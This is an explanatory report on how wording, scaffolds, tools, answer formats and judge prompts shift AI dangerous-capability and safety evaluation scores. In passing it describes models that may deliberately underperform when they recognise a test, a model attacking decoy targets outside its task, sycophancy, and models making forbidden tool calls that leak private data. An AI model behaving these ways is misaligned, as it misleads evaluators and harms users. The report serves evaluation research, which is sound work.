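# Separating dangerous capability from prompt and context effects in AI model evaluations

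## What does a dangerous-capability test measure besides the capability?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or helping a beginner make a biological weapon. Testers give the model questions or tasks, score its output and compare the score with a level they chose in advance. Developers use the result to decide whether the model has crossed a risk threshold, which safeguards it needs and whether to release it. Governments also act on these results. In June 2026, OpenAI showed the US government what its GPT-5.6 models could do before launching them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company began with a preview for a small group of trusted partners because the government asked it to.

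The score depends on the conditions of the test as well as the capability. Prompts, tools, time and the user's expertise all change performance substantially, as Carter Musheno notes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a series from the think tank CSIS. So does the scaffold, the software around a model that splits tasks, calls tools or combines several model calls. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from chatbots toward systems that act on their own adds more sources of variance.

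### What the tests decide

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts at least twelve developers that have published safety policies for their most advanced models, and these policies commonly include capability thresholds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind turns a threshold into a test. It works out a plausible route to severe harm, writes tasks as proxies for the skills that route requires, and maps the threshold to a specific score on those tasks. It then typically uses a low score to argue that the model lacks the capability and needs no special protection.

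OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two levels of cyberattack capability, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches Critical, the higher level, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Models at either level need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

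Concluding that a model meets a capability threshold requires different evidence from saying that this cannot be ruled out, and OpenAI did both with Astra. On 7 August 2026, while the model was still in development, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. By 1 September it had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the threshold. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later with stronger protections against misuse. In November it placed two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, at the same level, as thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

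### Capability, propensity and score

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a model as having a capability if it would usually succeed at the task if it tried. Testers of dangerous capabilities add the condition that the model has good prompts and suitable equipment, since an attacker would supply both. Propensity is what a model tends to do in a given situation, regardless of what it is able to do. A model that could explain how to build a weapon but reliably refuses has the capability without the propensity.

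*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully displaying it. A test score is separate from both, because it records performance on one occasion and under one set of circumstances.

OpenAI found that Astra was much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding vulnerabilities and building exploits, but had a lower propensity to attack targets outside its task. The propensity test gave the models very hard hacking tasks and placed decoy targets in the surrounding security infrastructure, to see whether they would attack those instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Across many models, capability and propensity seem only loosely related. In *PropensityBench* (2025), safe behaviour had a correlation of only about 0.10 with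 standing on LMArena, a ranking of general language ability. This doesn't show how propensity relates to specific skills such as virology.

Propensities can also affect capability scores. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) presents new benchmarks for four harmless traits, including risk aversion and the tendency to give opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. Systems with similar capability profiles but different traits showed predictable differences in task performance.

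### What goes into a score

A small formula keeps the ingredients apart. Let *p* be the probability that a model gets credit for one test item:

*p* = *a* × [*g* + (1 − *g*) × *L*(*θ* − *b* + *w* + *c*)]

- *θ* is the model's capability and *b* the difficulty of the item, on a common scale.
- *w* is the effect of the wording. It is zero for the best possible phrasing and negative for any other.
- *c* is the effect of the test conditions, meaning everything around the prompt: the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), answer format, tools, scaffold, computing budget and safeguards. It too is zero at its best.
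- *a* is willingness, the probability that the model makes a real attempt.
- *g* reflects the scoring method. It is the chance that an attempt without the skill earns credit anyway: a quarter for blind guessing among four options, close to zero where the model has to produce a working exploit.

*L* is the logistic curve, *L*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a probability and equals one half at *x* = 0. Examiners have long used models with *θ*, *b* and *g* to put pupils and questions on one scale, an approach called item response theory. The formula adds *w*, *c* and *a*. It is a simplification, because a phrasing that helps one model may hurt another, and a tool may matter only for some items.

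Chance also affects the score. Since *p* is a probability, a test score is the average of *p* over the items plus random error. On 100 independent items with *p* at one half, the standard error is 5 percentage points. Real tests of dangerous knowledge are also imprecise. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the coding model of that name scored 23.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, with a margin of 6.2 points either way. Qwen3-Coder scored 25.7% with a margin of 8, and human experts scored 22%. These scores are too imprecise to rank the three, though another model in the comparison, gpt-oss-120b, scored clearly higher, at 40.7%. Researchers often ignore this uncertainty. In a review of 445 benchmark articles that Ulurmak and Kurban cite in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

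Elicitation means getting a model to show its full capability through prompting, tools, extra computing or fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). In the formula, the tester tries to bring *w* and *c* up to zero and *a* up to one. The elicitation gap is how much higher the test score would have been with better elicitation. OpenAI's approach is to use the highest system settings and the best available scaffolds, which act on *c*, and a version of the model that almost never refuses, which acts on *a*. Its list of methods is open-ended but does not mention wording.

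### One question in four versions

The following question is a harmless stand-in for the laboratory questions in biological tests. A student copies a stretch of DNA from a spinach leaf and runs the product through a gel next to a "ladder", a commercial mixture of DNA fragments of known size. The finished gel shows nothing, not even the ladder. What went wrong? The ladder never went through the copying reaction, so the fault must lie with the gel. The student most likely forgot the stain that makes DNA visible.

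As a multiple-choice question, this might offer four causes: the wrong primers, spoiled leaf DNA, the wrong reaction temperature, or no stain. The new answer format mainly raises *g*, because a blind guess now succeeds a quarter of the time. *g* is actually higher than a quarter, because three of the options concern the copying reaction and one does not, so a practised test-taker could pick the odd one out without knowing anything about gels.

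An open question removes that help, but a grader must then decide whether "there is a problem with the gel" counts as correct, so the result also depends on the scoring method. Anthropic warned in November 2026 that such choices, including the arrangement of the answer options, can change results (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

Adding the line "This is a test" above the open question counts as a rewording, because the task and the correct answer stay the same. If this affects the result, it may do so by changing *a*, since a model that recognises a test may refuse or deliberately underperform. Anthropic raises this possibility in its risk report, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Giving the model a search engine and a laboratory manual changes *c*.

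As an invented example, suppose *θ* − *b* is 1, the wording is otherwise ideal, and working without tools subtracts one unit (*c* = −1).

| Version | Ingredient that changes | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open question, no tools | (starting point: *a* = 1, *g* = 0, *c* = −1) | 50% |
| Multiple choice, no tools | scoring method: *g* = 0.25 | 62.5% |
| Open question, no tools, "This is a test" | willingness: *a* = 0.8 | 40% |
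| Open question with tools | test conditions: *c* = 0 | 73% |

The capability is the same in every row. If the developer had set its threshold at 60%, it would have flagged the model based on two versions of the question and cleared it based on the other two.

The 40% score is also ambiguous. A weaker model that always tries, with *θ* − *b* at about 0.6, would get 40% on the open question too. The score alone can't distinguish that model from a stronger one that doesn't always try, so the tester needs another measurement in which only one factor changes.

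### Which variation is unwanted depends on the claim

If a developer claims that no user could get a dangerous result from the model, the claim depends on the most effective wording and conditions anyone could find, not on the average over ordinary prompts. This is the hardest claim to support, because testers try only some of the possibilities. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. Shah and colleagues add that an attacker may put in much more effort than the developer did. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes one exception, for skill at AI research, where Google does not expect outsiders to try significantly harder than its own staff. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

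It is much easier to show that a model *can* do the dangerous thing than to show that it can't. Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. A model does not do that by lucky guessing, and failures under worse prompts would not have weakened the finding. Benchmark scores are weaker evidence, even of capability. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known vulnerabilities, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the test material in training (contamination), so it built a new set of 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities.

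A claim about what typical users get should rest on the average result across the prompts and settings that people really use, so one unusually effective prompt that nobody else would write should count for almost nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card (a developer's safety report on a model) for that August's update, contains both kinds of test. OpenAI tested for disallowed content and mental health at the models' lowest reasoning settings, since most usage happens there. It tested for dangerous capabilities at maximum reasoning effort, to get what it calls an "upper bound". That term seems to conflict with the "lower bound" in OpenAI's own framework. The two are consistent only if "upper bound" means the result at the highest available setting, not the most that an attacker with better tools could extract.

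Average error rates depend on which conversations are tested. OpenAI built its content tests from deliberately difficult conversations and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Results also depend on the user, so a claim about what users can achieve must be tested with those users. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI had no significant effect on completing the multistage work.

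Comparing two models requires treating them equally. Anthropic wrote in its November advice that when a developer says a model is safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a particular set of tests. If an awkward phrasing lowers both models' scores by the same amount, the gap between the scores still reflects the gap in capability. If the phrasing happens to suit one of them, the ranking can be wrong even though both saw identical prompts. The tester therefore has to choose between giving both models the same prompts and spending the same effort on finding each model's best prompt. Graders and question sets must match too, which is why OpenAI tells readers not to compare scores directly across its system cards.

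When a model's scores vary with the wording of the prompt, a tester estimating typical use will want to average them. But if the tester is trying to rule out a capability, a wide spread is a warning that the model may score higher with a prompt that hasn't been tried.

### The findings of 2023 and 2024

Researchers documented prompt sensitivity on ordinary benchmarks before it became a concern in dangerous-capability testing. Melanie Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only formatting details such as separators, spacing and capital letters in prompts that included a few solved examples. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on a task could differ by as much as 76 percentage points between formats. They also found that a format that suited one model often did not suit another, which weakens any ranking based on a single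 format. Moran Mizrahi and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, paraphrased the instructions for 39 tasks and ran 20 models on them; both the scores and the order of the models changed with the paraphrase. They proposed using the best prompt's score for a builder who will tune one application and the average for a developer interested in general robustness. These results are now dated, and the 76-point difference was an extreme case on a model that is long out of date.

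## How far do scores move when only the wording changes?

Models from 2025 still lose points when a tester changes only the wording of a prompt, though usually far fewer than the 76 points that separated two formats in 2023. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Meta, has the fullest recent measurements. It compares scores on well-known benchmarks before and after altering the prompts in ways that keep the correct answers the same. None of these benchmarks tests a dangerous capability.

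### Four ways of rewording a prompt

Brittlebench groups its changes by the part of the prompt they affect:

- Word-level changes damage the text itself, with typos, missing small words such as "the" and "of", stray spaces, and words split in two or run together.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the prompt.
- Augmentation adds material, such as a persona for the model to adopt, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
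- Paraphrasing rewrites the question with different words, with different grammar, or freely. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote the paraphrases.

A change counted as preserving the meaning if the correct answer stayed the same and the question still contained everything needed to reach it. Three experts and a GPT-5 judge checked the four changes most likely to break this rule: typos, missing words, split words and merged words. The judge found 5 failures in 2,400 cases and agreed with the experts 94% of the time. The failures came from damage to critical phrases such as "greater than". About 98% of the experts' ratings of the paraphrases were 4 or 5 out of 5.

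The main experiment tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, logic and common misconceptions. The table gives results for five of the models. Each drop is the loss in average accuracy, in percentage points, under the most damaging change of that kind.

| Model | Accuracy on original prompts | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
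| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The study's headline figure, an average drop of up to about 21%, comes from the bottom row. Quotation marks around the prompt roughly halved the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 43.5% to 21.9%. Claude Opus 4.5 was much steadier. It lost 6.5 points with stray spaces, 4.6 with missing words and 4.3 with typos, and gained 1.5 points when the prompt was padded with spaces.

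Typos and missing words lowered GPT-5's score by 8 to 9 points, but nearly every other change except padding lowered it by 3.5 to 5.7 points, even extra spaces around punctuation. These oddly similar losses look more like the effect of some difference common to all the altered runs than of particular wordings. The 5.7-point loss for paraphrasing may therefore overstate the effect of paraphrasing, and its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.7 to 12.4. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might have lost fewer points at a higher setting. Both companies have since released newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, for which Brittlebench has no results.

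Typos lowered every model's score more than paraphrases did, but the default setting was heavy, giving each word a 50% chance of a typo. Real users do write carelessly, so the word-level column matters for claims about typical use. The people who write dangerous-capability tests presumably proofread their prompts, so the paraphrasing column is more relevant to them. Most models lost about a point or less there.

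These results may slightly understate the effect of paraphrasing because, as Romanou and colleagues point out, GPT-4o could have made the questions easier by putting them into standard language. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports larger losses, of 6 to 10 points, for two models with about 7 billion parameters on ARC, a set of school science questions that Brittlebench also uses. Model size can't fully explain the difference, because the smaller Qwen3 4B lost only 1.2 points to paraphrasing in Brittlebench. The quality of the paraphrases may account for some of it.

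Rewording can also change how models rank against each other. Romanou and colleagues ranked six open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) on each benchmark before and after each change, and a single change altered the order in 63% of cases. That figure counts any swap, even between nearly tied models, and excludes Claude and GPT-5. The average rank correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same, was 0.91 when extra spaces were added around punctuation and 0.63 when the text was padded with line breaks.

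Combining changes usually lowered scores more than making a single change. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, some pairs of changes lowered Qwen3 8B's score by up to about 45%, and the order of the two changes affected the result. Across all benchmarks, rewording accounted for up to half of the variation in whether a model answered correctly, according to the study. Each prompt ran only once, so this share includes some random variation.

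### Why rewording changes the output

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for the cause inside the models. A language model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and transforms that state layer by layer until it can predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word). Suppose two prompts with the same meaning produce the states *h*₀ and *h*₁, and the model then gives the correct answer the probabilities *p*₀ and *p*₁. Liu and Chu derive an approximate limit on how far these probabilities can differ:

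|log *p*₁ − log *p*₀| ≤ ‖*G*‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₀‖

*G* is the gradient, which measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the state. If the model brought prompts with the same meaning close together, much as an image classifier groups pictures of the same kind, the limit on the right-hand side would shrink and the answers would have to agree. The language models moved such prompts apart instead. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between two equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones, and the limit rose with it.

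Even when the limit is high, the answers may not differ. The approximation is also most reliable when the two states are close, and they don't stay close. Liu and Chu therefore made the two states identical at a chosen layer, and the model became less sensitive to wording. This supports their account, though it is not very surprising that identical states lead to more similar outputs.

The same analysis helps explain why typos do more harm than paraphrases. A typo breaks a familiar word into unusual tokens, while a paraphrase replaces a few words and leaves most tokens intact. Liu and Chu found that typos moved the internal state furthest, followed by slips in spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then paraphrases.

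They also compared how much the question and the template affect the output. The template is the fixed text around the question, such as the instructions and layout. They combined 12 templates with 500 questions from each dataset and calculated how much of the variation in the model's raw output scores came from the template and how much from the question. The template explained more in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2. This does not mean that the template matters more for accuracy, because a template that raises the raw scores of all four answer letters equally doesn't change which letter the model picks. The largest model in the study had only 4 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for current systems.

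Scores also depend on how familiar a model is with the phrasing. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compared models trained on the same knowledge in different wordings. Rephrasing the correct answers in a test opened gaps of more than 6 points between these models. The gaps shrank considerably when the test accepted several phrasings of each answer. A model can therefore lose points because a test uses a term that was rare in the model's training data.

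A model's score can fall on a reworded benchmark because the model is sensitive to wording, even if it has not memorised the original. Testers sometimes reword a benchmark to check for memorisation, and treat a lower score as a sign of contamination. But *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) points out that rewording can also turn wrong answers into right ones, which memorisation would not explain.

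### How much of the effect comes from the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring, not from the models. Many benchmarks use a program that searches the response for an answer in a fixed format. Others compare the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options instead of scoring a written response. Either method can mark a model wrong when it can answer correctly but expresses the answer in an unexpected way. In the formula for *p*, such a scoring error would look like the effect of a poor wording (a negative *w*).

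To test this, they ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and scored the responses both with the usual rigid method and with a second language model as a judge. The judge was given the question, the correct answer and the response, and judged whether the response meant the same thing as the correct answer.

On the harder ARC questions, Gemma 2, a small Google model, scored anywhere from 25% to 90% under the rigid method, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points under that method and half a point with the judge. (Hua and colleagues report a range of 17 points with the judge, but 12 results with so small a standard deviation cannot be that far apart; 1.7 would fit.) The average rank correlation between templates for the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the rigid method already recognised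 equivalent mathematical expressions and the rankings were stable under both kinds of scoring, so a careful scoring program can apparently work as well as a judge.

Some sensitivity to wording remained. People checked 50 questions per benchmark, each answered under all 12 templates. The model was either right every time or wrong every time on 73% of the questions, but on only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The average score can stay steady while individual answers change, because gains and losses cancel out. They cancel less reliably in a short test, and in a dangerous-capability test with a dozen tasks, one changed result moves the score by about 8 percentage points.

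The objection explains part of Brittlebench's results, because it used the kind of rigid extraction that Hua and colleagues criticise. Models could reason freely, but they had to put the final letter inside a particular tag, and the scorer read nothing else. When the prompt included a few solved examples, padding it with quotation marks reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy to 10.7%. Blind guessing would have scored roughly 20 to 25%, so the scorer probably failed to extract many of the model's answers. The 21.6-point drop in the table, for the same model and kind of padding, may have the same cause.

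Claude Opus 4.5 provides a better test. In a separate analysis of typos, missing words and stray spaces, Romanou and colleagues left out every question where the program failed to extract an answer. Claude's accuracy still fell by 2.8 points. In the main results, the same three changes lowered its accuracy by an average of 5.1 points, which suggests that extraction failures caused much of the drop, although the two figures weight the benchmarks differently. Asking Claude to reason step by step before answering reduced the drop only slightly, to 2.4 points. Changing the text therefore has a small effect even without extraction failures, at least when the text is badly damaged.

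Brittlebench also reports a failure that better answer extraction would not fix. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark that runs the model's program to see whether it works, word-level changes cut the success rate of Qwen3 32B from 37% to under 1%. The model often copied split words from the prompt into its code, and the program then failed to run. The model's reasoning may have been sound, but that code was still unusable.

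The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and the answer format without adding typos. Brittlebench's paraphrases, the closest match to these changes, had little effect on most models.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

When a judge model replaces a rigid scoring program, the wording of the judge's prompt can also affect scores. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected responses from six models to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a test of safe behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every response as harmful or not under 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The versions differed in whether they asked for a claim-by-claim analysis and whether they gave the judge an expert persona. Each of the four combinations was worded in three ways.

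DeepSeek V3 judged between 13.3% and 37.5% of the same responses harmful, a difference of 24.2 points. Changing only the surface wording within one combination moved its rate by up to 20.1 points. The average swing across the six models was 13.4 points, but GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1. The same one of the three wordings was usually the strictest in all four combinations. Its persona version called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of a "senior AI safety evaluator". Zhang had no human verdicts to compare with, so the study can't show which wording is the most accurate.

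Most of the instability came from copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the test. Their harmful-response rate varied by 39.6 percentage points, enough to shift the overall rate by about 10 points. The rate varied by only 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 points for cybercrime requests. The 4.3-point change is still large relative to the average rate for chemical and biological requests, which was 5.5%.

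This weakens the case for judges more in some kinds of test than in others. The judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* compared responses with a correct answer, and using a different judge model barely changed the results on the ARC questions. Zhang's judge had to assess whether a response was harmful without a correct answer to compare it with. Virology questions with an answer key resemble the first case. Tests that ask for a complete laboratory protocol and grade it against general criteria are closer to the second, so for those the tester should also try rewording the judge's instructions.

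### Tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy

In 2026, participants in an AI safety training programme spent five days examining whether rewording a prompt changes a model's propensities as well as its accuracy. They tested 14 models for honesty, willingness to persuade, and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). They used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the prompts in 26 ways, from typos and formatting to tone and framing. They expected more capable models' scores to vary less and deeper changes to have larger effects.

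Rewording the prompt mostly didn't push scores consistently up or down. A change that made one model look worse often had no effect on another model, or on the same model in a different test. In the sycophancy test, rewording moved the scores of almost all the models more than repeating the same prompt did. The evidence for this was weaker in the other two tests.

Presenting a situation as hypothetical increased sycophancy, the only consistent effect. The increase was larger in less capable models, though a few weak Llama models account for much of that pattern. With 26 variations and three tests, some effects will stand out by chance. Hypothetical framing also arguably changes the situation, not just the wording. The study started from only two prompts each for honesty and persuasion and three for sycophancy, so it is weak evidence of how common such effects are.

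### Tests of hazardous skills

There is very little evidence on how wording affects scores in tests of hazardous skills. No published study appears to have reworded the Virology Capabilities Test and measured the change in scores, even though developers still use the test. The evidence on other hazard tests is indirect.

The closest study in cybersecurity changed the material the model works on rather than its instructions. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration that included the UK's AI Security Institute, used 16 hacking challenges from two public collections, Cybench and InterCode. In each challenge, the model has to recover a secret string from a program or file. The researchers rewrote the program code without changing the underlying solution, and ran nine models from 2025 in 13 configurations.

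The models solved 98% of the original challenges and 97% after Honarvar and colleagues renamed every variable and function. Adding a mixture of useless loops, conditions, functions and comments reduced the rate to 64%. An obfuscation tool, which encrypts text in the program and compresses the code, reduced it to 28%. Almost 98% of the failures occurred because the model reached its 200,000-token limit, so the changes seem to have lengthened the work more than they caused wrong answers. The researchers had deliberately chosen challenges that models could already solve, so the study could hardly have found a change that raised the scores.

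In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), government testers from the UK, the EU and Australia varied the agent prompt, among other settings, when they ran two open models on Cybench. But some prompts added advice to reason step by step, which goes beyond rewording. The testers also used a different randomness setting for these runs, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the prompt.

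In biology, most of the evidence concerns WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) found that scores on WMDP's biology questions changed with the wording, but in models that researchers had altered to remove hazardous knowledge. The wording of the answer options also matters. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), three models all chose the correct answer to 405 of the 1,273 biology questions without seeing the question. If they had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on about 20.

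*DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on designing dangerous mutations. It averaged each model's results over three versions of the prompt, which differed only in the wording of their headings, to reduce the influence of any single version. This makes the final score more stable, but three sets of headings cover only a small fraction of the ways to phrase such a task. *RefusalBench* (2026) varied the system prompt for 36 biology prompts, but it measured how often models refused rather than what they could do.

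Even a small wording effect could matter when comparing models on these tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons. The Beam model came first, but only one percentage point separated the top five models. If paraphrasing moves scores on this test as much as it moved most models' scores in Brittlebench, rewording the questions could change the ranking.

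## How far do scores move with tools, answer format and computing budget?

Changing the test conditions can move scores much more than paraphrasing does. Some of these changes alter what the test measures, while others make it a fairer test of what the model can do.

### A scaffold that changed the question

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models from February 2026 with and without scaffolds and scored 60,112 responses. The four benchmarks cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusal, so most of the evidence concerns safe behaviour and none concerns dangerous capabilities. Gringras preregistered the hypotheses and analysis, but later added a sixth model and the sycophancy benchmark, and changed the main statistical model.

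Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds:

- ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and simple tools, such as a calculator.
- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise a draft answer, which the first copy may then revise.
- Map-reduce splits a question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results.

Across all the benchmarks, the models gave safe or correct answers 75.9% of the time without a scaffold, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences under 2 points as negligible. Map-reduce lowered the rate by 7.3 points, to 68.6%.

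The benchmarks that suffered most, on bias and truthfulness, use multiple-choice questions. As an invented example, suppose a passage mentions that Robert and Margaret both asked for help with a phone, and the question is which of them is bad with technology. The options are Robert, Margaret and "not answerable", and the last is correct. Map-reduce handles the question in three steps:

1. The model reads the passage, question and options, and writes a few narrower questions, such as "What does the passage suggest about each person's skill with phones?"
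2. Separate calls to the same model answer the narrower questions. Each call sees only its own question, usually without the options, so nothing tells it that "not answerable" is a possible answer.
3. A final call receives those answers along with the original question and its options, and picks one.

Gringras traced 150 runs of this scaffold. The answer options appeared in the first step's input in 75 runs, but in only 8 of the second step's 423 inputs. The options were available again to the final call, but that call also used answers to different questions.

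Gringras checked this explanation by adding the options to every call in the second step and rerunning 200 bias and truthfulness questions on five models.

| Model | No scaffold | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.5% | 78.5% | 93.0% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.0% | 50.5% | 70.5% | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 84.5% | 67.0% | 78.0% | 63% |
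| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 73.0% | 79.0% | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.0% | 71.5% | 71.5% | 0% |

The missing options therefore explain most of the loss for three models and none of it for Llama 4. The estimate for GPT-5.2 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4% to 67%. The repair also told the model to consider the options, so it did slightly more than restore the missing text. Longer reasoning does not seem to cause the loss, since scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points when Gringras asked five models to reason step by step without splitting the question.

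Map-reduce had almost no average effect on sycophancy because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out. In this benchmark, users describe themselves and then ask for an opinion, and the model passes if it picks the answer the user would not favour. On the same questions, Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

The narrower questions may explain part of this difference. Opus 4.6 repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in its narrower questions for about half the items, and its pass rate was 18.7% on those items, compared with 46.0% on the rest. Llama 4 repeated them for only a quarter of the items and also did much worse on those. So splitting the question may have removed some of the social pressure for Llama 4 but preserved it for Opus. This is only a correlation, and Gringras looked for it after seeing the results.

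The critic also changed some scores despite its near-zero average effect. When a passage in the bias test did contain the answer, adding the critic reduced accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%, because models answered "unknown" too often. In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and made the instructions to look for bias stricter. The strictest version lowered Mistral Large 2's score on the bias test by 22 points and Opus 4.6's by only 2.3. A scaffold's effect can therefore depend on its internal prompts as much as on its structure. Gringras advises testing each combination of model and scaffold rather than relying on one combined safety score, which the study could not show to be reliable.

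Opus 4.6 also helped build the test software, which could have subtly favoured it. Without Opus in the analysis, map-reduce still lowered the average by 5.6 points.

### Multiple choice and open answers

Gringras also asked five models the same 220 questions with and without answer options. Removing the options raised the rate of non-sycophantic answers from 33.7% to 53.3%, truthful answers from 79.3% to 85.0% and unbiased answers from 94.3% to 99.2%. It lowered accuracy on MMLU, the academic knowledge test, from 85.4% to 76.2%. The model that looked least sycophantic was GPT-5.2 with options and Opus 4.6 without them.

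A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so these gaps of about 5 to 20 points combine the effects of answer format and scoring method.

The MMLU result is the most relevant to capability tests, and guessing could explain much of it. If a model knows 76.2% of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, it will score about 82%, which accounts for 6 of the 9 points. Three of the 50 questions also referred to answer options that the open version didn't show. Without those three, the gap in direct calls shrank from 8.8 points to 6.0.

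Software errors can produce even larger gaps. Gringras found a 48-point gap between two commercial scaffolds on factual questions. The scoring program had counted the pronoun "I" in longer responses as a choice of option I, and fixing this reduced the gap to 15 points. In another test, no model ever chose "unknown", which looked like severe bias until Gringras noticed that the software had left the options out of the prompt. Gringras found both errors only by reading the prompts and responses. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists software bugs among the reasons not to rely on success rates alone.

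### System prompts and tool calls

The system prompt can change how a model uses its tools. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) placed six models in simulated workplaces, including a drug trial, a law firm and a school. The models could call tools that searched records or exported documents. Users tried to get private data, often with tricks such as falsely claiming authority.

The researchers compared three system prompts. One was neutral, one added an instruction to check that each action was authorised, and one urged the model to use its tools proactively. The table shows how often each model made no forbidden tool call. The last column gives the range again, counting only conversations in which the model used at least one tool.

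| Model | Neutral | Told to check authorisation | Urged to use tools | Range (points) | Range when tools were used (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 21 | 9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 33 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 29 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 39 | 4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 45 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 57 | 4 |

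Cartagena and Teixeira conclude from the small ranges in the last column that the differences mostly reflect how often a model used tools at all, not how well it told permitted calls from forbidden ones. DeepSeek's results fit this account. When urged to use tools, it made no tool calls in 35% of conversations, up from 7%, and the researchers could not explain why. But a model that recognises an improper request and refuses immediately also makes no tool calls, and the last column leaves out those refusals, so it can't show that the models have equally poor judgement.

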